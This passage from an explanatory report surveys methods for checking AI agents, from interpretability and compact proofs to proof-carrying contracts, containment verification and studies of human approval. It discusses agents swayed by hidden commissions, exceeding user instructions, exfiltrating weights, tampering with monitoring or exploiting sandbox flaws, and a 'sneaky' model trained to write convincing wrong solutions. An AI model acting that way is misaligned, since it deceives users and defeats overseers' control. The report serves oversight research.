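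In the test with hints, Guo and colleagues also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. The copies that changed the answer most also tended to change the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that training made the answer and the explanation rely on some of the same internal activity. The test covers only questions in which the researchers name a factor and ask about its effect, and a family that doesn't know about the commission wouldn't know to ask such a question.

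Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so better than other models trained to explain those same computations. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports evidence against special access. Models predicted the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than the setting used for other models' text, and some standard tests of self-explanation could be solved without access to the model's internals. A correct self-description may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave.

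### Proofs built from a network's internals

Knowing how a network works can also support a claim that others can check without trusting whoever studied the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on a very simple task. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right about 99.92% of the time on average.

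The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The result is exact, but the method quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs and doesn't show how the network works. Gross and colleagues therefore studied the networks and found that they give much more weight to larger numbers, then copy the number with the most weight to the output.

They used this knowledge to shorten the proof. For example, the network's answer on the input 5, 9, 40, 12 must be right if it is right on certain simpler inputs, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12, because the network combines the numbers through a weighted average. The simpler inputs have the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other value. There are far fewer of them because many inputs reduce to the same simpler ones. Shorter proofs also use the finding that a number's weight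 depends almost entirely on its size.

Each proof has two parts. A general theorem shows that a certain calculation on a network's weights never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The rest of the proof is the record of that calculation for one particular network. A proof's length therefore depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

| Method | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy the proof guarantees, on average |
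|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how weight depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the worst case | 2 million | 34.9% |

The theorem is true even if the researchers have misunderstood the network. Where their account is incomplete, the calculation uses the worst case, so a mistaken account weakens the guarantee without making it false. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate account gave stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to test explanations of a network for accuracy and simplicity together.

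Assuming worst-case errors becomes a problem as networks grow. If an account of ten components is off by up to 0.1 on each, the errors will usually partly cancel, but a proof that can't show this has to allow for a total error of 1. In some of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, such errors accumulated until the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero, although the network was almost always right.

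Later researchers obtained stronger guarantees for small networks that do algebra, but they still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in many layers of the original network with a single set of features. In principle, a general procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the original network. The guarantees are meaningful for some individual layers, but for a whole language model they remain too weak to rule anything out. The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, which is tiny by current standards.

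Other researchers certify narrower claims about larger networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two components of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated names. They asked whether each component would keep focusing on the same word under every sufficiently small change to the numbers that represent a sentence. At the smallest change they tested, they could certify this in all 60 test sentences for one component but in only one sentence for the other. So only one of the two has a stable role, despite their shared label. The certificates cover such small changes that they don't extend to a different sentence. Even changes two to four times as large go only 3% to 7% of the way to replacing a word with its nearest neighbour.

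Many accounts of a model's internals also describe a simpler stand-in for part of the model. Researchers train the stand-in to imitate a layer and read recognisable features from it, such as one for disease or office life. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can replace most of the leading features. They then computed guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates across a range of similar inputs. On GPT-2 the limits were loose, especially in later layers. Training a stand-in to keep this limit low reduced the limit by about 90% at one layer, but even then only two or three of the 20 leading features were certain to remain after rewording. Part of the instability came from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings.

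The family could use a proof of this kind to rule out all but a small influence from commissions. The method of Gross and colleagues works with any formally defined score. The score could be 1 if the agent books the same hotel when the commission moves to a competitor, and 0 if it doesn't. A guaranteed average of 0.99 would show that moving the commission changes at most 1% of bookings for a stated range of requests, without anyone having to interpret the agent's words. But no current method gives a useful bound like this for a language model that can book hotels.

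The family could instead test the agent by sending the same request several times with the commission attached to different hotels. This is another form of the hint experiment, and it works only if the family controls what the agent sees. It would also miss a preference the agent learned in training. If the agency trained the agent on years of commissioned bookings at the Belvedere, the agent might keep choosing that hotel after the commission ends.

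## From a valid proof to the outcome people wanted

An agent with honest motives and valid proofs can still leave the family overcharged or stranded. In a proof-carrying contract, the agent's proofs are about the records held by the Airlock, the program that checks each call, while the family cares about its bank account and its holiday. Two further conditions are needed to connect the records to what the family cares about. Fidelity means that the records still describe the world accurately. Adequacy means that if the records are true and meet the written terms, the family gets the protection or result it intended.

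### Requirements and specifications

Software engineers dealt with the same gap long before AI agents. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson analysed it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. Domain knowledge describes how that environment behaves with or without the machine. A specification is also a wish, but one that a machine can implement directly and that helps satisfy the requirement.

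Traffic lights show how the requirement, the specification and domain knowledge fit together. The requirement is that cars on crossing roads don't collide. The specification is that the lights never show green in both directions. The requirement follows from the specification only with the domain knowledge that drivers stop at red and that cars already in the junction have time to leave it. An engineer can prove that the controller meets its specification, but a driver who ignores a red light can still cause a crash.

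Zave writes in her summary of the paper that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". On this view, a statement about the Airlock's records, however carefully written, can only be a means to what the family requires, which lies outside the Airlock.

### Fidelity, adequacy and Theorem 3

Ciliberto and colleagues turn this into two assumptions, which they add to the four behind their first theorem (sound checking, tool models that cover everything, safe control and faithful execution). They write ρ(*w*, *s*) when the recorded state *s* is a valid description of the state of the world *w*. A description may be cautious, so "at most 1,900 euros charged" is valid whether the hotels have charged 1,900 euros or 1,870.

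- **A5, fidelity.** ρ(*w*, *s*) holds when the contract starts. If it holds when a permitted operation begins, it holds at every moment of that operation.
- **A6, adequacy.** If ρ(*w*, *s*) and the constraint *C*(*s*) both hold, then Safe(*w*) holds, where Safe is the intended protection, written as a condition on the world. If the contract has a goal, records that meet it must likewise imply the intended outcome in the world.

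According to Theorem 3, if A1 to A6 are true, the world satisfies Safe for as long as the contract runs, whatever the agent sends. The first theorem shows that the records always satisfy *C*, and applying A5 to each operation in turn shows that they always describe the world. Together with A6, these two facts imply Safe. A corollary is that the agent can collect its fee only when the goal holds in the world as well as in the records.

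A payment ledger shows what the two assumptions demand in practice. The Airlock pays each hotel through a provider that issues payment instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. Each booking therefore has three amounts:

| Booking | Charged by the hotel | Provider's limit | Recorded in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 880 | 900 | 900 |
| Night 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
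| Night 3 | 490 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,870 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

Here ρ means that in every row the charge is at most the limit and the limit is at most the recorded amount. Adequacy then follows by adding up the rows, since the total charged can't exceed the total recorded, which *C* keeps within 2,000 euros.

Fidelity also requires the Airlock to record each amount before it asks for the instruction, never to lower or delete an entry, and to reuse the same identifier if it retries. Anyone who reads the Airlock's code can verify this. The provider must also refuse any charge, fees included, that would go over a limit. Because the provider is another company, the family and the agency can only gather evidence that it does this or accept the risk.

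### A fee that the ledger never recorded

Some providers let a merchant exceed a limit by a tolerance. If the tolerance is 10% and each hotel uses all of it, the three nights cost 990, 550 and 550 euros, or 2,090 in total. The ledger still shows 1,900. Every proof was valid and *C* holds, but the family has paid 90 euros more than its limit.

Coverage (A2) doesn't detect this failure, which is in the link between the records and the charges. A2 requires the tool models to include every state that the records pass through, and they did. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording the limit plus the tolerance. The first two nights then take up 1,540 euros of the budget, and the agent can prove a third booking acceptable only if its limit is at most about 418 euros.

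Fidelity also depends on what people take a record to mean. A booking confirmation could mean that the hotel's system sent a confirmation at noon, or that the hotel is holding a room now. The first stays true even if the hotel cancels, while the second can become false at any time. A digital signature proves who sent the confirmation, but it doesn't prove that the family has a room, because the hotel may have overbooked. If the agency's payment depends on the family having a room, someone has to establish that the hotel keeps confirmed bookings until they expire, and that the family's booking hasn't expired when the agent requests payment. A clock reading taken a few minutes before the request isn't enough, because the booking could have expired since then.

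### A flight and a hotel on different dates

A contract can be inadequate even when every record is true. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could book a flight that arrives on 3 July and returns on 6 July, and a well-rated hotel for three nights from 10 July. The trip would be within budget and the confirmations genuine, but the bookings would be unusable together because the hotel stay starts four days after the return flight.

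Whether A6 rules this out depends on how the parties wrote the intended outcome. If they wrote "the family holds a return flight and three hotel nights", then A6 is true and easy to prove, and the mistake is in their description of what they wanted. They could compare that description with a more careful one, but at some point a person has to compare a formula with an unwritten intention, and no proof covers that step. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this and list incomplete protection among the risks that the parties may knowingly accept.

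Such gaps are more dangerous when an agent searches hard for the best result the clauses allow. If mismatched dates are cheaper, an agent told to save money will find them, whereas a careless human assistant would probably have booked matching dates out of habit.

As a partial remedy, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest "formalizer" agents that draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for permitted outcomes that the parties would dislike. Such an agent could show the family the trip with the wrong dates before anyone signs. This seems helpful because people often recognise a bad outcome more easily than a missing clause. But it is so far only a suggestion, and a search that finds no bad outcome doesn't prove there is none.

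### Where verified systems have failed

Ordinary verified software has a record of use that shows which assumptions fail, which proof-carrying contracts lack. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs and ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code.

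Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and built a tool that caused realistic network and disk faults. When they found a bug in one system, they checked whether the others had it too. They found 16 bugs and reported them to the developers, who confirmed or fixed nearly all of them.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
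| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could lead IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar example was always true |
| The protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in these protocols and found none. That is impressive, because the protocols are notoriously hard to implement and mature unverified systems have many such mistakes. Proof seems to have worked where people applied it.

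The bugs in the connecting code resemble the unrecorded fee. Chapar's algorithm, for example, needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, and a lost update could stay missing forever. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proofs didn't cover how much memory the function would use. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

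One of the specification bugs more closely resembles the mismatched trip. Clients of such a system usually expect each request to be carried out exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this behavior, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the consistency property they had set out to prove doesn't cover it. Both sides may be right about the definition, but a user who relied on the word "verified" could still have ended up with two bookings from the altered program.

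The study covered only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, too few to estimate general failure rates, and it did not cover bugs in operating systems and hardware. But it is useful for anyone who builds an Airlock to know that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools and the connecting code. These parts typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything users had to trust. A testing kit aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

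An agent's tools have far more connecting code than these systems did. They need some for each outside service, such as a payment provider, a hotel's website or a consulate, and whoever runs those services can change them without notice.

### Translating intentions into formal statements

Language models now draft many specifications, including the company rules that staff approve in AWS Greenlight. A proof checker can't measure the quality of these drafts, so they need to be compared against another standard. Ciliberto and colleagues report that when Viennot and colleagues (2025) translated a standard set of mathematics problems into the language of the proof assistant Rocq, people reviewed whether each translation kept its original meaning. Human review works for a fixed set of problems but is slow for an agent that needs new statements every day.

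The mistranslation rates in Ren's test on questions about tables, 1.7% and 3.3%, are low for a single question, but a contract has many clauses. If each of 20 clauses had an independent 1.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong clause would be about 29%. At 3.3%, it would be about 49%. Real contracts may have fewer errors because people review the drafts, or more because a goal like "a hotel that suits the family" lacks the definite meaning that a question about a table has before anyone translates it.

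Ciliberto and colleagues propose evaluating contracts partly on adversarial examples, in which the formally permitted outcome differs from the intended one.

### Specifications that are true of any behaviour

The worst translation is one that forbids nothing, and Chapar's faulty check shows how easily this happens. The check was in an example program and was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Inside a branch that ran only when the post said "Uploaded", the program checked that the post wasn't empty, when it should have checked the photo. The condition could never fail, so it passed verification without testing anything.

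A clause that looks sensible can also fail to constrain the agent. If the booking tool never adds hotels to the record, "Every recorded hotel has a rating of at least 7" is true whatever the agent books, because the record is empty. Similarly, a specification that only describes what the program does is true of that program even if the program has bugs.

This last risk is serious when a language model writes a program's specification after reading the program. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, try to prevent it with an information barrier. They verified PocketFlow, a small framework that receives an AI model's proposed actions and carries them out. Their proof assumes that the model could propose any action, so it holds for every model. It shows that the framework reads files only inside a permitted folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps.

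Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal material in stages. In the stage that states the safety property, the model sees a description of the framework's interface and a template for properties, but not the code. The property is then locked. A later stage sees the code and builds a formal model of it, but can't weaken the property. The specification and proof must then pass three tests before the final verification:

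1. The text parses and type-checks within 30 seconds.
2. A version of the proof stripped of its main content must fail. If it succeeds, the specification demands too little.
3. A version with a plausible mistake, written by a language model, must also fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the system on two small applications, each with and without the barrier, for a total of four runs. Every run passed all three tests, and the verifier accepted every final proof, but one of the four results was partly empty.

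The first application read files, which the template could describe directly, and the barrier made little difference. The second searched documents to answer questions, and the template had no fields for its data. With the barrier, the model used an existing field as a stand-in, so the safety property still restricted something. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left the field blank. The property then applied to an empty list, so it was true of any behaviour. The three tests missed this because they examine a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney conclude that the tests are necessary but not sufficient, and propose also checking that each safety property applies to something that can occur.

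They also say that the barrier rules out tautological specifications "by construction", which is true only in a narrow sense. A model that writes a property without seeing the code can't copy the code, but it can still write a trivial property such as "true". Separately, the property protects the documents only if the stand-in field really corresponds to them. Because the result comes from four runs by the system's designers, it is best read as a demonstration that a specification can pass sensible tests, have a machine-checked proof and still be empty.

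### A checklist where full formalisation is out of reach

Some requirements cannot be stated formally. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes a method for these cases. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI model write a program from a description in ordinary language, and "abductive" refers to reasoning by forming hypotheses. The method treats the model as having no reliable knowledge of the world, the program or the user's needs, so it uses the model to generate hypotheses that, if true, would make the program adequate.

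In the example, Alice works on software that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering. She has three requirements:

- The program returns an integer risk score, a decision (flag, ok or review) and a list of reasons.
- The scoring follows good practice against money laundering.
- The reasons contain no speculation or accusation.

The model repeatedly splits the claim that the program is adequate into smaller claims, until each one looks precise enough to check. Software then tests whether each group of smaller claims implies the larger one, and tries to verify the smallest claims by analysing the program. Whatever it can't settle goes on a checklist for Alice. If everything on the list is true, the program is adequate.

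The method works best on the third requirement. "Contains no accusation" has no formal definition, but the program can produce only seven sentences as reasons. Software can confirm that the list is complete, and Alice then reads all seven. The method works less well on the second requirement, which the model splits into four claims about risk categories, weights and thresholds. Alice still has to judge whether those four amount to good practice, and one of them leads to the claim that the weights and thresholds are appropriate, which is most of the original question.

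The published example also contains a mistranslation. Alice asked for an integer score, but the model's formal version of her first requirement allows any real number, and the program rounds its score to two decimal places. A score of 7.25 would pass a check against the formal version. The method puts the translation on Alice's checklist, so she could notice the error, but only if she compares her words closely with the formal version.

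Another claim in the example, that an account with an equal or higher score never gets a milder decision, shows why checking is worthwhile. A note marks the claim as one that software can verify, but as written it can be false. The program decides before it rounds the score, and it flags accounts at 8 or above. If it can subtract fractional amounts for mitigating factors, an account at 7.996 gets "review" and one at exactly 8 gets "flag", though both show a score of 8.00. A proper analysis of the code should find this, and Alice would then see a failed claim on her list instead of a confidently worded paragraph.

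Murphy and colleagues describe ongoing work and report no evaluation. They produced the example with a free version of GPT-5.2 and some manual corrections, and are building support for the method in Lean. The method's usefulness will probably depend on how long the checklists get for a realistic program and how much of each list restates the hard question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of these ideas would apply them to AI's effects on the world in general. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

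- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of a specified harm. The earlier proof that a car crashes with probability at most 0.01 gives such a bound, using a world model with three states.

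Andrew Dickson raised the main objection in 2024, which is that no adequate model of the world can be had. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A proof establishes something about a model, and about the world only as far as the model is accurate.
2. The worst harms people fear from AI would come about through biology, human behaviour and whole societies.
3. Nobody can model these accurately enough to prove that an action won't cause such a harm.
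4. Therefore no proof can guarantee that an AI system won't cause one.

Doubt about the model can account for most of the risk that remains after a proof. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to 1% if the model is right, and there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk could then be as high as 5.95%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the chance that the model is wrong. A better proof that lowered the 1% to one in a million would still leave a total risk of up to about 5%.

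Defenders can accept the first step and dispute the third, because a guarantee may require modelling only a small part of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues present their contracts as a development of the guaranteed-safe approach, and note that the model can focus on the quantities in the contract. The ledger, for example, needs only three amounts for each booking, not a model of how hotels work. The model also has to include only what may happen, not predict what will, so it can be crude as long as it includes too much rather than too little. If it includes too much to be useful, designers can instead restrict the agent to a few tools whose effects they understand.

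Moon and Varshney take this last reply furthest. They argue that many of the most feared failures, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server, making irreversible payments or tampering with monitoring systems, require the agent to take an action at the boundary of its software. A framework that doesn't offer that action prevents the failure, however capable the model is.

This answers the objection for harms that consist of a recognisable action, but not for harms that depend on what a permitted action leads to. An agent permitted to send email can deceive the recipient, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee. They also concede that a framework with a general-purpose command line loses most of its protection, although many useful agents need one.

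Moon and Varshney's claim that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve also assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the verified framework. Ordinary sandboxes and operating systems have to enforce that, and they class sandboxes as having only empirical support. They cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The theorem remains true however capable the model is, but a more capable model is more likely to find such a flaw and so make the theorem's assumption false.

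By 2026 parts of the programme work at a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues had identified the human labour needed to write specifications and proofs as a bottleneck, and language models have begun to do some of that work, as the PocketFlow proof shows. But PocketFlow has only four types of action, and verifying larger frameworks such as LangChain remains future work. Proof-carrying contracts have machine-checked theorems and a scripted example. Neither project quantifies the risk that its assumptions are false, so neither offers the quantitative guarantee of the original proposal. Their guarantees are absolute if the assumptions hold, and the evidence for the assumptions comes from code review, testing and the promises of outside companies.

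The objection and the replies are therefore largely compatible. A family can get a well-supported guarantee about its budget, because money moves through a few channels that keep records. Nobody knows how to write the world model for "this agent will do no serious harm", and the 2026 projects don't attempt it.

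## Whether people can use certificates and explanations

The guarantee on the family's budget depends on a clause that someone had to read and accept before signing. People also judge the explanations an agent gives, and they decide whether an action may go ahead when the software can't settle the matter. Reading a specification properly requires working out everything it permits, while judging an explanation requires deciding whether one particular answer is right. People approving an action often have only seconds to decide whether they want it to happen. Researchers have tested people on all three tasks, and the results are mostly discouraging.

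### Reading a specification

Designers often recommend formal specifications on the grounds that people can read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in papers on temporal logic published between 2012 and 2022. They found 25 papers that made the claim, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal specification and proof. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. Next to the grid was a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to linear temporal logic. It can express conditions such as "from step 0 to step 20, stay at least two squares from every red robot".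 Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan meets the specification but allows blue to lose.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a pool of 60. They got 13.6 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but judging every specification valid would give 50% on average, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

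Most of the mistakes were in calling a specification valid when it allowed blue to lose. Participants made this mistake more often than they judged such specifications correctly, though they were right more often than wrong about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A family could make the same mistake with its travel terms if it read the clauses on budget and rating, pictured a pleasant trip that satisfied them, and signed without looking for bad trips the terms also permit, such as one in which the hotel stay begins after the flight home.

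Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols in the formulas do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the subject best were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether the answers were right or wrong.

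These figures don't predict how well an engineer would check a real robot. Participants may have done worse than an engineer would, because the task was new to them and a wrong answer cost them only 67 cents. But their specifications were also short, with at most 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest mobile robots need longer ones.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic. They began the project after two of them heard a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years they gave questions to students on a university logic course and to researchers who had used the logic before. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the three later rounds.

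| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (course of 57) | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |

The operator people most often left out when writing formulas was "always" (□). For example, the earlier goal that every request eventually gets an answer is written □(request → ◇answer). Without the □, the formula covers only a request made at the first moment of the run, so an agent could satisfy it by answering that request and ignoring all later ones.

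Many people misunderstood "until" when they read formulas. Besides W, under which the approval may never come, the logic has a strong version, U, which requires the second event to happen. Under U, "no payment until approval" also requires the family to approve at some point, so a run with no payment and no approval violates it. Nine of the 11 students who thought aloud read U as if it were W.

Language models now draft many specifications, so people are left mainly with reading them. Greenman and colleagues found that people make fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. However, their reading task was to put a formula into English, which is easier than the task Siu and colleagues set, because a person can restate a clause perfectly and still overlook an outcome it allows.

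### Judging an explanation

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tried to explain why experiments on AI explanations give such mixed results. They consider cases in which an AI recommends an answer, possibly with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They ask when the two together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. Their argument has four steps:

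1. An explanation produces complementary performance only if it helps the person to accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.
2. To do this, the person must be able to tell whether the recommendation in front of them is correct.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its recommendation, which usually doesn't show whether it is correct.
4. Therefore most explanations won't produce complementary performance, and the exceptions will be those that make the answer easier to verify.

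The third step is the least obvious. Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that influenced it, which praise the special effects. These reasons look sensible, but the label is wrong because the review ends by calling the film terrible. An AI can also give bad reasons for a right answer. A person who notices them may then reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

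A maze is the opposite case. If the AI says a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace the path much faster than they could solve the maze. The path works like a certificate and, like some certificates, is one-sided, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove the maze has no exit. But if the person wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld expect the AI would have to show the shortest path to each.

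Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful if people can verify its answers. In one example, a person sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy, and an AI is right 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI is correct, they can accept those answers and sort the remaining 90% of images themselves. If they are still 80% accurate on those, their overall accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

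Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanations helped people to verify the answer.

| Did the explanation help people verify? | Comparisons | Team did better than person or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, all ambiguous |

In the three ambiguous cases, teams also did better than either member alone when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

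The pattern fits the argument well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" after the experiments' results were published. Some of these decisions were also borderline. In two of the experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and were given the AI's reasons. Fok and Weld put the experiment with interactive explanations in the first row and the other in the second. A stronger test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

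Fok and Weld also accept some counter-evidence. An explanation can reveal that an AI is unreliable without showing the right answer, as when a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung. Some studies found that such obvious errors helped people decide better, but Fok and Weld reply that these cases are rare. Other questions can't be verified in advance by any method, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

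If the argument is right, a person deciding about one booking needs a justification more than a faithful explanation. Fok and Weld similarly consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, although they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Many user studies measure neither verification nor learning. Winikoff's experiment on contrastive explanations, for example, measured trust and preference but not whether people caught errors.

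Fok and Weld also question how researchers count overreliance, which usually means accepting a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's advice is sensible even when it proves wrong, so Fok and Weld would judge the person's strategy rather than the result. But if the person accepts everything, their approval gives no protection against the remaining errors, which may be the ones that matter most.

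### Training models to write solutions that people can check

If people need answers they can verify, developers could train models to produce them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school mathematics problems.

Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People judging these solutions became slower and less accurate.

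They then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

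The sneaky role gives the verifier harder mistakes to learn from in the next round. In one example from a late round, two people need enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution is orderly and explains every step, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, its answer is four gallons instead of three, and $100 per person instead of $75.

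Kirchner and colleagues tested the effect on people by giving solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they judged the untrained model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. According to The Decoder, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

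However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated the loss, because they required the model to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training progressed, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the finding holds, a developer who trains for checkability also produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors, and has to keep that model away from users.

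The experiment supports Fok and Weld's argument in one respect, because people's accuracy changed when Kirchner and colleagues changed how easy the solutions were to check. But they didn't measure whether people and the model together did better than the model alone. They also used a single set of easy problems with known answers. The training needs known answers in order to reward correct solutions, and a task such as a travel agent's choice of hotel doesn't have one.

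The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to follow. A small model could therefore stand in for a hurried person only within a certain range of sizes, and a developer would have to find that range again for each new prover.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) follow a suggestion by Kirchner and colleagues to use separate models for finding correct answers and for making the solutions easy to check. They train the first model to find correct answers, then leave it unchanged while they train a second "translator" model to rewrite its solutions, so the first model no longer has to give up accuracy for clarity. Their stated aim is to let less capable AI systems check the results, so whether the method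 helps people needs to be tested separately. The translated solution also doesn't have to follow the steps the first model took, so it is a justification of the answer, not an explanation of how the model found it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Several systems described earlier pass difficult cases to a human reviewer. Zhu and Wang's server does this when an agent's account is incomplete, and He and Yu's does it when a change is risky. The safety of these systems therefore depends on how well the reviewer decides.

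Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how well 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three designs. In the first, the participant approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

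| Design | Requests for approval per person | Overreaching actions that went ahead | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 10 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 60% | 129 seconds |

The problem is clearest in the second design. The language model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them.

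Standing rules did worst. People had time to think when setting them, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under this design, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the model-based design was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

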